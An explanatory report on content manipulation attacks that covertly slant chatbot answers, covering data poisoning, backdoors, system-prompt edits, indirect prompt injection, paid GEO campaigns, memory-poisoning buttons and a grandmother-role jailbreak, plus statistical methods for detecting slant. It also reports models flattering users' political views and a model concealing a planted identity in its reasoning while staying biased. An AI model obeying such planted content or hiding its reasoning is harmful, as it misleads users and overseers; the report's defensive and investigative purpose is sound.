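# Content manipulation attacks on generative AI: how outsiders and insiders slant a model's answers, and how to detect and stop it

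## How a chatbot's answer is made, and where others can influence it

A content manipulation attack is a covert attempt to make a generative AI model's permitted answers favour the attacker's interest. In March 2026, a Chinese chatbot recommended a nonexistent smart wristband to people who asked which one to buy, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). An industry insider had invented the product, the Apollo-9, in an afternoon at the request of the state broadcaster CCTV, for a demonstration on a consumer-rights programme. Its supposed features included "quantum-entanglement sensors" and a "black hole-level battery life". *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two mainstream models began recommending it within hours of a dozen or so promotional articles being uploaded. The users' question was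 ordinary, and the answer broke no rule and contained no sign that somebody had arranged it.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product built around a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. Suppose someone asks it, "Which fitness wristband should I buy?" The reply depends on the text the model learned from, the later tuning of the model, standing instructions that precede the conversation, pages the product fetches to answer the question, and notes it keeps about the user. Different people can influence each of these, and the resources needed vary widely. Depending on where a change is made, it may affect a single reply or everyone who uses the model.

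### Pretraining on web text

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and the code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates how a model learns with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model fills the gap more or less at random. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly so that likelier words score higher, and repeats this across millions of sentences. This first phase is called pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

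Training on a page slightly changes a model's weights, but OpenAI says its models don't keep copies of the pages they train on. If a brand often appears near the words "best wristband" in the training data, the model therefore becomes more likely to name that brand in a sentence about wristbands, whether the praise came from a thousand customers or one marketing office.

The provider (the company that trains the model) uses public web pages, forums and blogs, datasets from partner companies, and material supplied by users, human trainers and its own researchers. So anyone who can publish on the open web can try to get their text into the training data, without an account at the provider or much technical skill. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), political consultant Tim Chambers advises candidates to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge repository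 of web data used to train many models.

Publishing a page costs almost nothing, but using it to influence a model's training is harder. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives the size of its datasets as trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the company filters out spam and takes steps to remove duplicates. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a planted page survived the filters, and the page cannot affect the model's weights until the provider's next round of training.

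Data poisoning is the planting of material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. If it works, it affects every user of the model and every product other companies have built on it, until the provider retrains or replaces the model. A backdoor is a variant in which the trained-in behaviour appears only when a chosen word or topic occurs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classes both as persistent attacks and places the attacker in the supply chain, along the path data takes to the developer.

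### Tuning

A pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, which is called post-training or tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on chosen examples, such as good answers to typical questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the preferred kinds of answer more frequent. Much of a model's manner comes from post-training, such as how readily it recommends a product by name or how it treats a disputed question.

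Few people have much influence over this stage at a large provider. They include the staff who write the guidelines for raters, the raters themselves, and the suppliers of example answers. A guideline that rewarded answers naming a particular wristband would shift recommendations for everyone, and no public web page would show why. Ordinary users have a little influence too, because OpenAI may use ChatGPT conversations to improve its models unless the user opts out, but one person's conversations are a tiny share of the total.

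Many more people can alter an open-weight model, because its developer lets anyone download the weights. They can fine-tune a private copy, which takes few resources compared with pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by another model. A slant added this way affects everyone who uses that copy. The original model is unchanged, so the attacker still has to persuade people to adopt the altered version or supply it to a company that will use it.

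### The system prompt

A trained model is only one component of a chatbot. The provider adds a chat window, web access and filters. Other companies, called operators, build their own products on the same model, such as a customer-service assistant for a bank or a shop. Both the provider and the operator place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, and the user normally does not see them. These instructions may set the tone, list topics to avoid, or tell a retailer's assistant to suggest wristbands that the retailer has in stock.

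OpenAI trains its models to follow a "chain of command" when instructions from these parties conflict. The platform (OpenAI itself) comes first, the developer (the operator) second and the user third. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither operators nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can.

Changing the system prompt requires edit access, which people usually get by working for the provider or the operator, or by stealing credentials. The edit may be one sentence long and needs no training run. It affects every user of that product until somebody removes it. It doesn't change the model's weights, so other products that use the same model are unaffected. If two companies' assistants run on the same model but only one shows a slant, that suggests the slant comes from that assistant's system prompt, its filters or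 the pages it fetches.

### Pages fetched for the occasion

A model's training ends at a certain date, but wristbands change every season. Many chatbots therefore use retrieval, in which the product turns the user's question into a search, fetches documents or web pages, and gives their text to the model to use in its answer. A company can also use retrieval with its own files, and an assistant with access to a mailbox can use it with email.

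The people who write this material have no connection to the provider and don't need one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the term "external-content adversary" for someone who controls content that a system may later retrieve or summarise, such as web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets or code repositories. Such a person can influence an answer in two ways. The first is to publish claims, true or false, in a form that search tools pick up and models tend to repeat. Marketers call editing pages for this purpose generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation. The second is to include instructions, perhaps invisible to a human reader, that the model follows as though they came from its user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*.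 They warned that it could make search chatbots hide particular sources, summarise documents wrongly or carry undisclosed advertisements, and that users would believe the result because of the models' confident tone.

Retrieval is the cheapest way for an outsider to influence a chatbot's answers. *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work* describes promoting a fictitious deodorant brand with an $11.25 web domain and about an hour's work on a three-page site. Firms also sell this as a service. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) gives prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three-month subscriptions sold on Chinese shopping platforms. One seller told CCTV that it guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform, but nobody appears to have audited that claim.

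A planted page affects any user whose question brings it up, for as long as the search tool keeps returning it. The effect can fade. The blogger aritang, who relayed the CCTV broadcast in English, quotes a GEO manager as saying that his firm had to keep publishing new articles because the AI companies' algorithms update weekly.

How quickly manipulated content appears in a chatbot's answers can indicate how it got there. Chinese officials and newspapers called the Apollo-9 affair "data poisoning", but the articles almost certainly reached the models through retrieval, because the recommendations began within hours and pretraining takes weeks or months. ByteDance said that such systems had not affected its chatbot Doubao, as Cheng reported. Alibaba said only that the technique did not affect the "core reasoning capability" of its model Qwen. That can be true even if Qwen's answers are wrong,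 because a fetched page changes the model's input but not the model itself.

### Stored memory

Some assistants also keep notes between conversations. According to Microsoft's security researchers, these notes hold personal preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and explicit instructions such as a request to cite sources. When the user returns, the product gives the model the relevant notes. If someone who once mentioned a heart condition later asks about wristbands, the model may list those with a pulse alarm first.

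The user is supposed to write these notes, but other people can plant them. Microsoft's researchers found companies that had put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. The button opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Planting a false or biased note to affect later conversations is called memory poisoning. Over 60 days, the researchers counted 50 distinct prompts of this type from 31 companies, all real businesses. These figures count attempts, and Microsoft says their success varied between assistants and over time. To try this, a company needs only a free website plugin and a click from the visitor.

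A planted note affects only one person, but it can influence that person's conversations about wristbands, loans or medicines for months, long after they have forgotten the button. Deleting the note stops this, but the user has to think to look for it.

### Writing the answer

When the model starts to write, its input is one long text containing the system prompt, the notes, the fetched pages and the user's question. The model uses its weights to score each possible next word based on that text. The software then picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Designers intend the model to follow the instructions and treat the pages only as material, but it receives both as language. Greshake and colleagues trace the weakness to retrieval, which blurs the line between data and commands.

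A chatbot chooses each word partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers, and one odd recommendation is poor evidence of tampering. The finished text also doesn't show where a slant came from. Citations help a little because they show pages that the product fetched, but they don't reveal who paid for a page, and a slant from training or the system prompt can appear without any citation. Once the reply is complete, the provider or operator can still run it through a filter, usually to block harmful content, though a filter could also suppress a rival's name or an awkward event.

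### Who does this, and what they want

Companies and the marketers they hire want sales, so they try to get a chatbot to recommend their products first, cite them as the authority on a subject, or leave out a competitor. They mostly do this through web pages and, more recently, through stored memory. The founder of one Chinese GEO firm told CCTV that "Every business loves it", and that his clients hoped others would not use the practice while they carried on. Someone who buys a bad wristband loses little, but the same methods can be used to sell investments, a danger that Caixin Global's *How gamed AI answers can lead investors astray* (August 2026) discusses.

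Political campaigners want the chatbot to describe their candidate favorably, or to name the candidate when a voter asks who is best on taxes or housing. In Reuters' *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship estimates that about a quarter of eligible American voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. Reuters obtained a pitch in which a consultancy offered Mike Minogue, a Republican running for governor of Massachusetts, hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, paid placements on websites that the models already cite, and repeated changes to the content until the answers matched his platform. His campaign did not respond to Reuters, and the pitch does not show that anyone carried out the plan. Firms that do this work charge from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring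 to tens of thousands with consulting and advertising.

Many people use the same route honestly. Marketplace describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots did not recognise the contest as real. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on the election site Ballotpedia so that the race would show up. He did this openly, and his opponents benefited as much as he did.

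States want chatbots at home and abroad to repeat their account of a war, a border or a government. Like any other outsider, a government can publish its narrative in bulk and hope that models learn from it in training or retrieve it when answering, a practice some researchers call LLM grooming. It can also pressure the AI companies under its jurisdiction, and so influence anything a provider controls. China Media Project argues that such pressure has already left Chinese models "hardwired with political bias". In December 2025, China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about models slanted toward Western perspectives.

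Employees and contractors may have direct access to training data, ratings or the system prompt, which outsiders lack. They may act from conviction or a grudge, or because one of the parties above pays them. Since editing a system prompt costs nothing, the main obstacle is the employer's internal review.

The provider can influence every stage, and an operator can influence most of what surrounds the model in its own product. Either may want to promote its own goods, satisfy a regulator, please an owner or avoid controversy. Their conduct is the hardest to judge from outside, because building any chatbot means deciding which text to filter out and which answers to reward, and a slant can be hard to spot among many defensible choices. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and evaluated,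 so an outside investigator usually has to start with the chatbot's answers.

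## Telling a content manipulation attack from a jailbreak

The chatbots that recommended the Apollo-9 wristband produced nothing that a content filter would block. Much of the research on attacking chatbots deals instead with jailbreaks, in which someone tries to get text that a filter is supposed to stop. The two kinds of attack can use the same tricks, and writers often confuse them. An investigator who confuses them will look for the wrong evidence, and a company may buy a defence against the wrong attack.

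A jailbreak is an attempt, usually by the user, to obtain output that the model's rules forbid. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) gives a well-known early example. ChatGPT declined to explain how to hot-wire a car, but the user, who knew the information was off limits, got the steps by asking it to play a late grandmother who used to describe them at bedtime. Most of the attacks that Rossi and colleagues collected in 2023 also came directly from the user, and the usual aim was to get around a restriction.

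A content manipulation attack is normally meant to mislead the person typing the question. We defined it at the start as a covert attempt to make a generative AI model's permitted answers favour the attacker's interest. The word "permitted" separates it from a jailbreak. Because the definition requires only an attempt, a campaign counts even if it fails, but an accident never does. The attacker's interest need not be money, since a government may only want people to believe its account of a border dispute. The word "covert" matters most in the doubtful cases below, because much legitimate business involves openly trying to influence what people read.

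### The origin of the idea

The idea goes back to the paper in which Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection. They sorted the possible harms into six threats: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. They classified by threat because they expected techniques to change quickly. "Manipulated content" covered disinformation as well as the wrong summaries, hidden sources and undisclosed advertising mentioned earlier.

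In an attack such as data theft, the attacker gives the model a malicious side task, for example coaxing the user into revealing their name. In content manipulation, the attacker corrupts the task the user asked for, which is harder to spot. A chatbot that asks for your name while discussing the weather is behaving oddly, but a summary of an article looks the same whether or not somebody has tampered with it. Greshake and colleagues also saw the model run further searches for evidence that supported the planted claim, which would make a false answer look better researched than an honest one. They expected the risk to grow where users find checking difficult, as with a long document or a source in a foreign language.

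The definition used here is wider than Greshake and colleagues' in one way and narrower in another. They were classifying the effects of indirect prompt injection, so their category covers only that route. A slant can also enter through training data, tuning, the system prompt or a web page that contains no instructions. But their category includes summaries that are wrong in no particular direction, where the attacker leaves the choice of error to the model. Random errors might help someone who wants people to distrust a search engine, but they don't move answers toward a side. They are a borderline case under the definition used here, and a test for slant would probably miss them.

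### What the attacker is trying to achieve

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates the two goals in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which lists four objectives for attacks on generative AI. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system properly. In a privacy compromise, the attacker extracts restricted information. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system do its intended job badly and "produce output that aligns with the attacker's objective". In misuse enablement, attackers "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its use". NIST does not list this last objective for older, predictive AI.

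A jailbreak is a form of misuse enablement, whereas most content manipulation attacks are integrity violations. Integrity violations are a much broader class, which also includes attacks that need not influence what anyone believes, such as tricking an AI agent into running an attacker's commands on a company database.

The fit is also imperfect because NIST measures a violation against the system's "intended objectives". If a provider quietly trains its assistant to praise the provider's own products, the assistant is doing what its owner intends, so it is hard to call this an integrity violation. But a customer who asks for impartial advice is still misled, so the definition used here covers that case. A security taxonomy has good reason to leave it out, since its purpose is to help owners protect their systems from other people.

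On a presentation slide, Vassilev, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, shortened the purpose of integrity violations to "Cause incorrect model output". Read literally, this excludes a slant made of true statements. For example, an answer can list three real faults of one wristband and omit three equally serious faults of another without containing an incorrect sentence. NIST's full wording covers such an answer because the answer aligns with the attacker's objective.

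### The two attacks compared

| | Jailbreak | Content manipulation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks the question? | Usually the attacker | Usually someone with an ordinary question and no part in the attack |
| Whom does the attack deceive? | Nobody who reads the answer; the attacker gets past the provider's safeguards | The person who relies on the answer, and often the operator or provider as well |
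| Does the answer break a content rule? | Yes | No, although the method may break a law or the terms of service |
| What counts as success? | One forbidden output | A shift toward the attacker's interest over many answers |
| Would refusing to answer help? | Yes, a refusal defeats the attempt | Seldom; the question deserves an answer, and silence may suit the attacker |
| Can the victim notice? | The provider can recognise a forbidden output in its logs | Rarely from one answer; somebody has to compare many answers with a baseline |

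The row on refusal matters most in practice. Providers have put much of their safety work into teaching models when to decline, which makes sense when the request itself is dangerous. But a question about which wristband to buy is harmless, and a shopping assistant that declined to answer it would be useless. Refusing may even achieve the attacker's goal, if that goal is to have a massacre forgotten or a rival's safety record left out.

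Logs are also less useful for identifying the attacker in a content manipulation attack than in a jailbreak. To counter attacks by users, NIST suggests that companies monitor activity and ban accounts whose owners seem malicious. But in content manipulation, the account in the log usually belongs to the victim. The attacker may have only published a page or supplied some training examples, without ever opening the chatbot.

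Showing that a content manipulation attack succeeded requires a baseline, meaning the answers that the same model gives to the same questions without the suspected influence. Suppose a chatbot names a certain wristband in 20 of every 100 answers, and the figure rises to 35 after a marketing firm plants its pages. If the pages only ever add recommendations, 20 of those 35 answers would have named the wristband anyway, so even someone who knew all about the campaign could not tell whether it caused a particular answer. An investigator can see the campaign's effect only by comparing the 35 with the baseline of 20. A jailbreak needs no such comparison, because a single answer containing hot-wiring instructions proves that the restriction failed.

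### The same technique can serve either goal

The distinction doesn't depend on how the attacker gets in. NIST's chart of attacks lists some techniques under several objectives because the same technique can serve each of them. Indirect prompt injection, data poisoning and backdoors appear under both integrity violation and misuse enablement.

In 2023 Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak prompt but followed one planted in a web page. An attacker could therefore use a page to obtain forbidden text. The researchers also used a page to bias answers to permitted questions, and they borrowed a jailbreaking method to make the model summarise falsely. The two attacks get confused partly because a jailbreaking technique can be used for content manipulation, as it was in that experiment.

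Data poisoning can also be used for either attack. According to NIST, poisoned training data can make a certain word act as a universal jailbreak whenever a user types it, or make a model summarise incorrectly whenever a certain phrase appears. The attacker has to type the jailbreak word to benefit from it, but with the incorrect summaries the attacker waits for other people to bring up the topic.

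An attacker can also slant a model's answers without injecting any instruction. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes several ways to do this. An attacker can add false texts to the document collection that a company's chatbot consults, so that it gives a prepared answer to a particular question. If a developer tunes a model on users' ratings, an attacker can submit ratings in bulk to influence later output. The guide also describes an attack on image generators, many of which use a language model to improve the user's request before making the picture. Someone who tampers with that language model can make it add a brand name to every request, so that the brand appears in the pictures. A user who asks for a photograph of a runner then gets one wearing a particular company's shoes, and has little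 reason to suspect anything.

A hidden instruction on a web page shows that somebody tried to control the model, but only what it tells the model to do shows what they wanted. Failing to find a hidden instruction is only weak evidence that the answers aren't slanted.

### How published definitions blur the difference

Many studies use the word "manipulation" for something much closer to a jailbreak. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, propose a three-layer defence for chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They give the attacker three possible goals, which are to override the operator's instructions, extract confidential information, or achieve "behavioral manipulation". They define success at the third as a response that triggers "a policy violation flag under standard content moderation",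 even though their description of this goal includes misinformation. A friendly recommendation of the Apollo-9 would trigger no such flag, so it would not count as manipulation under this definition.

The defence follows the same logic. Its last layer scores each response with Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content, and blocks the response if the score reaches 0.5. It also compares the response with a sample answer written in the chatbot's intended persona, and sends the response for review if the cosine distance between them exceeds 0.40. Cosine distance measures how far apart two texts are once a program has turned them into lists of numbers. A biased answer in a customer-service assistant's polite manner would probably be close to the sample. An earlier layer scans retrieved documents for phrases that try to override instructions or change the chatbot's role. A fake review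 that only praises a product contains no such phrase, and the framework allows retrieved documents to supply facts.

Ahmed and colleagues report that the three layers together cut the share of successful attacks from 71.4% to 11.3%, averaged over three models. Some slants might fall under their first goal, if the biased answer departs measurably from the operator's persona or policy. Otherwise, the result is evidence about injected commands, leaked prompts and content that moderation would flag. It doesn't show that the layers protect against slanted product advice, and Ahmed and colleagues don't claim that it does.

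Other writers define the terms differently. Rossi and colleagues observe that "jailbreaking" has become nearly a synonym for prompt injection, especially in online forums. This causes trouble because, in five of their six classes of direct injection, attacks aim only to get past security measures and produce malicious output, while their classes of indirect injection have more varied aims, including misinformation and biased answers. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) distinguish the terms by scale in *Generative AI Misuse*. They say a prompt injection usually seeks a harmful or incorrect output from one query, while a jailbreak seeks to dismantle the model's safety mechanisms altogether. NIST treats jailbreaking as a kind of direct attack by the user in one chapter, but in another lists it as a technique that third parties can use to violate integrity.

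These usages are all defensible, but they make the labels unreliable. To tell whether a study or product is relevant to slanted answers, readers need to check what counted as a success in its tests. A test that counts only failed refusals or text flagged by a moderation tool measures jailbreaking, even if it is labeled as something else.

### Four questions for a doubtful case

Four questions are enough to tell a content manipulation attack from a jailbreak in most cases: whose interest the change serves, who it is hidden from, what authority whoever made it had, and what baseline the answers have shifted from.

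The first question is whether a person or organisation that stands to gain did something to cause the change. The second is mainly about the person who relies on the answer. For example, a disclosure that only the provider's lawyers have seen doesn't help a customer choosing a loan.

Authority depends on a person's role. A user may decide what kind of text to request for their own purposes, and an operator may decide what its product is for and which goods it sells. The author of a web page may offer claims but has no right to give the model orders, and a contractor who edits a system prompt against the employer's wishes has no authority at all. Authority can justify an open preference but not deception. A provider has the right to change its own model, and a law may even require it to leave out certain events, but a user who takes the resulting answers for an impartial account is still deceived.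 Authority also determines who else has been wronged. If the attacker lacked it, the provider or operator is also a victim and will probably want to help with the investigation. If the provider made the change, the investigator can't expect such help.

The definition covers attempts, so a firm that plants fake reviews has carried out an attack even if no chatbot ever repeats them. But to claim that the attack worked, an investigator must show that a chatbot's answers differ with and without the planted reviews.

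Suppose a campaign worker asks a chatbot for fifty posts attacking an opponent's tax plan and publishes them under invented names. The worker knowingly asked for one-sided text, so nobody has manipulated the model's answers. If the rules forbid such requests and the worker tricks the model into complying, that is a jailbreak. Otherwise it is a dishonest use of a tool that worked as designed. Marchal and colleagues, who analysed 191 cases of misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024, separate tactics that exploit a system's capabilities from tactics that compromise the system itself, and this dishonest use belongs to the first group. They also found a growing grey area of political outreach and self-promotion that breaks no terms of service but still blurs the line between authenticity and deception. The posts may well deceive people, but those people read them on social media and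 never consult the chatbot. The campaign becomes a content manipulation attack if the worker spreads the posts across dozens of websites so that chatbots will pick them up, because the target is then the answer a stranger gets when asking a chatbot about the tax plan.

Honest search optimisation is not an attack, even though it serves somebody's interest and often shifts a model's answers. A manufacturer is entitled to publish accurate specifications under its own name in a form that chatbots can easily read. The transit candidate in Denver who arranged profiles for himself and his opponents did much the same. It becomes an attack when the manufacturer writes reviews in the names of invented customers or hides instructions in the page. The distinction is less clear when a company's blog ranks the ten best wristbands and puts its own first. Visitors to the blog can see who wrote the ranking,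 so if a chatbot repeats it without mentioning the source, the fault lies at least partly with the chatbot's design. But if the company wrote the ranking because it expected chatbots to drop its name, it intended readers not to know the source. Whether the ranking is an attack therefore depends on the company's intent, which outsiders can rarely prove.

A labelled advertisement passes the test because the reader can see who paid. This is why Greshake and colleagues' threat category specifies undisclosed advertisements. But the label must cover everything the payment changes. If a chatbot shows a sponsored wristband in a marked box, and the sponsor's money also moves that wristband up the unmarked list above it, the label covers only the box. An investigator can check for this by comparing the unmarked list with a baseline produced without the sponsorship.

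Operators may also have a point of view. A political party can build an assistant that defends its manifesto, and a vegan charity can build one that never suggests meat. If the assistant says whose it is, users can allow for the slant. This disclosure has to be visible where people use the product, and it excuses only what users would expect from it. A voter would expect the party's assistant to praise the party's housing policy, but not to give the wrong polling date to people who seem likely to vote for someone else. The disclosure also doesn't cover a slant in the underlying model that the operator doesn't know about.

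A model's answers can be slanted without anyone intending it. A model may favour famous brands simply because people write about them more. Greshake and colleagues cite research in which models tuned on human feedback tended to repeat the user's own political views back to them, apparently because raters like to be agreed with. Such biases can do as much damage as an attack, but Marchal and colleagues exclude biased outputs from their definition of misuse where there is no "discernible actor involved", and NIST also leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Measured slant therefore never proves an attack by itself. An investigator also needs separate evidence that a person was involved, such as a payment, an edit history or a network of sites with one owner.

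The distinction weakens once somebody discovers the slant. Suppose a provider learns that its model happens to favour the provider's own products, keeps the finding secret and leaves the model alone because sales are good. Nobody attempted manipulation in the ordinary sense, but the provider benefits from the slant, has concealed it from users and could have corrected it. Whether a deliberate failure to act counts as an attack is partly a matter of convention, but it seems fair to count it from the moment the provider decides to keep quiet.

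### The objection that no answer is neutral

A more basic objection is that every answer involves selection. Any account of a war depends on choices about where the story begins, whether to use the word "invasion", whose casualties to mention first and which sources to trust. A list of five recommended wristbands leaves out hundreds. There is no neutral standard against which to measure these choices. The model's baseline isn't neutral either, because it results from the provider's filters, the raters' tastes and the accidents of what people have put online. On this view, "slant" is a name for answers that the speaker dislikes, and a "content manipulation attack" is publicity by the other side. The literature is open to this objection. For example, Greshake and colleagues contrast biased search results with "a neutral stance", which they don't define.

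The premise is largely right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the definition compares a model with itself. An investigator can ask the same model the same questions with and without a set of planted pages, and check whether the pages shift the answers in favor of the people who planted them. This works even if the original answers were already biased. People who disagree about whether those answers were too kind or too harsh to a country can still agree that the pages changed them.

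The charge of manipulation also depends more on concealment than on content. People who disagree about a war can agree that readers ought to know when a government has arranged the answer. To check whether a complaint is merely partisan, one can ask whether the person responsible would accept the same treatment from a rival. The Chinese marketing founder's clients apparently would not, since they liked planting content but hoped that others would refrain. Many cases raise no issue of neutrality. The Apollo-9, for example, does not exist, so every recommendation of it was wrong from any point of view.

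This reply establishes that somebody changed the answers, but not that the new answers are worse. A company might use an invented reviewer to correct a real error about its product, which would make the answers more accurate. By the test above, this is still a content manipulation attack because the company concealed its part, but an investigator would be wrong to call the result misinformation. Governments can make a similar argument. China's Ministry of State Security has warned of models slanted toward Western perspectives, and an official who believed this could regard a secret publishing campaign as restoring the balance. An investigator can use the comparison to expose the campaign's secrecy, but not to decide which account of the world the model should have given.

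Sometimes investigators can't test a model without the suspected manipulation. They can delete a stored note or switch off web search, but outsiders have no copy of a commercial model trained without the suspect pages, and training one would cost far more than any investigator could afford. Instead, they have to compare the model's answers with those of an earlier version, a competitor's model or a panel of human experts. Each of these has its own biases, so a difference between two companies' models, for example, may show only that the companies made different choices.

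Slant is hardest to judge when every competitor plants pages. If ten wristband makers do so and an investigator removes one maker's pages, the remaining web is still shaped by the other nine. That maker's pages will seem to have raised its ranking, though they may only have restored it to where it would be if nobody had planted anything. Removing all ten makers' pages gives a different baseline and may reverse the verdict on the same company. Both comparisons are legitimate, so a report of slant has to state which influences the investigators removed and which they left in.

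## Measuring whether answers are slanted, and whether readers are moved

Suppose two sides, A and B, are in dispute, such as governments with rival accounts of a war or two makers of wristbands. Someone suspects that planted pages have slanted a chatbot's answers toward A. To test this, an investigator chooses a set of questions and a baseline, asks each question repeatedly with and without the suspected influence, scores the answers, and checks whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain.

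### Choosing the questions and the baseline

The questions should be ones that people really ask, in the neutral words they would use. Search logs, forums and customer emails are good sources. A loaded question such as "Why does B keep lying about the border?" may get a one-sided answer even from a chatbot that nobody has tampered with. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the company's models stayed close to its standard of objectivity on neutral prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones.

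The investigator should settle the list of questions before seeing any answers, to avoid keeping only those that gave striking results. Including some questions on topics of no interest to the suspected attacker also helps. If the answers about washing machines change as much as the answers about wristbands, a general update to the model is the more likely cause.

The best baseline is the same model's answers on the same day, without the suspect source. Anyone who runs their own retrieval system can get this by keeping two copies of the document collection, one with the suspect pages and one without. With a commercial chatbot, switching off web search removes legitimate pages as well as planted ones.

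An investigator who suspects the training or the system prompt may have to use an earlier version of the model for comparison, though providers change many things between versions. Providers also withdraw old models, which can then no longer be tested. An organisation that expects to be a target should therefore save the model's answers to a fixed list of questions about once a month, starting before anything seems wrong.

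Answers in another language can also provide a baseline, since a campaign that publishes only in English may not affect the answers in Portuguese. But models learn about a subject from different sources in different languages, so the answers may have differed before the campaign began. A gap that widens after the campaign begins is stronger evidence that the campaign changed the answers.

With a mirrored question, the investigator asks for the best arguments for A, then for the best arguments for B, and compares the answers. Developers rely on this method because it needs no earlier version and no access to the document collection. However, the comparison is valid only if the two sides deserve equal treatment. If A has recalled a faulty wristband and B has not, a fair chatbot should treat them differently. Mirrored questions are more useful when combined with another baseline. If the chatbot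 already favored A without the planted pages, the investigator can check whether the margin grows when they are present.

### Repeating each question and scoring the answers

Because a chatbot picks its words partly by chance, an investigator needs to know how much its answers vary when nothing has changed. *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of planted documents that slant answers on controversial topics, measured this by putting the same questions twice to a system with a clean document collection. Even without an attack, the second answer counted as a successful shift toward the target opinion on two or three of the 30 topics (6.7% to 10%), depending on the model. The real attack succeeded on roughly 30% to 57% of topics, depending on the model and the search tool. That is well above the chance variation, but a subtler attack could be hard to distinguish from it.

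Answers also vary with the wording of the question. To account for this, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested models on 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six versions, including a negation and a reversal of meaning, and combined these with 12 sets of instructions. They collected 30 answers to each of the 72 combinations, or 2,160 answers per statement. A single wording would not have revealed when a model agrees with both a statement and its negation, and so has no stable opinion on it.

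Their score for a model's stance on a policy is a simple average:

stance = (1/n) × Σ aⱼrⱼ

Here n is the number of statements that bear on the policy. The term aⱼ is +1 if agreeing with statement j supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it, and rⱼ is the model's response, from −1 (disagree) to +1 (agree). A result near +1 or −1 means that the model's answers consistently favor one side, and a result near 0 means that they don't. Researchers usually score open-ended answers on a coarser scale. Chen and colleagues gave 0 to answers that opposed a proposal, 1 to neutral answers and 2 to supportive ones.

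Measuring stance alone misses omissions, suspect sources and planted claims. An investigator can measure omissions by listing in advance the facts a competent answer should contain and counting how many appear. To check sources, the investigator can calculate the share of citations that lead to the suspect sites. To check claims, the investigator can look for details that exist only in the planted material, such as the Apollo-9's "quantum-entanglement sensors". Such a detail is good evidence of where the slant came from, as well as of the slant itself, because the model is unlikely to have got it anywhere else. But a chatbot may repeat a claim to debunk it, so the scoring sheet needs to distinguish between endorsing a claim, reporting it and rejecting it.

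An answer can also be slanted by what it emphasizes. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give the example of a speech that was well received and contained some controversial claims. A sentence that ends on the controversy leaves a different impression from one that ends on the applause, though both report the same facts. They list 38 such techniques in seven groups: selection of information, framing and emphasis, loaded language, agency and causality, sourcing, rhetorical deflection, and double standards of evidence. Each choice is defensible in a single answer, and the slant becomes visible only when someone compares many answers about both sides.

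A chatbot's own explanation of its answers can't replace this comparison. In an experiment from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, answered political questions while playing a partisan. Under simple instructions, its written reasoning mentioned the assumed identity in 18% to 89% of cases. When the researchers told it to hide the identity, its reasoning never mentioned it, but its answers were about as biased as before, or more so.

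### A worked example

Suppose answers favour A 50% of the time without the planted pages and 65% of the time with them. How many answers does an investigator need to detect the difference?

By convention, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. A test with 80% power detects a real shift of the stated size four times in five. The number of answers needed in each condition is then approximately:

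n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 166

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% level and the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no results scatter by chance, and the last term is the square of the shift. A slightly more exact formula gives 170, so the investigator needs about 170 answers with the planted pages and another 170 without them.

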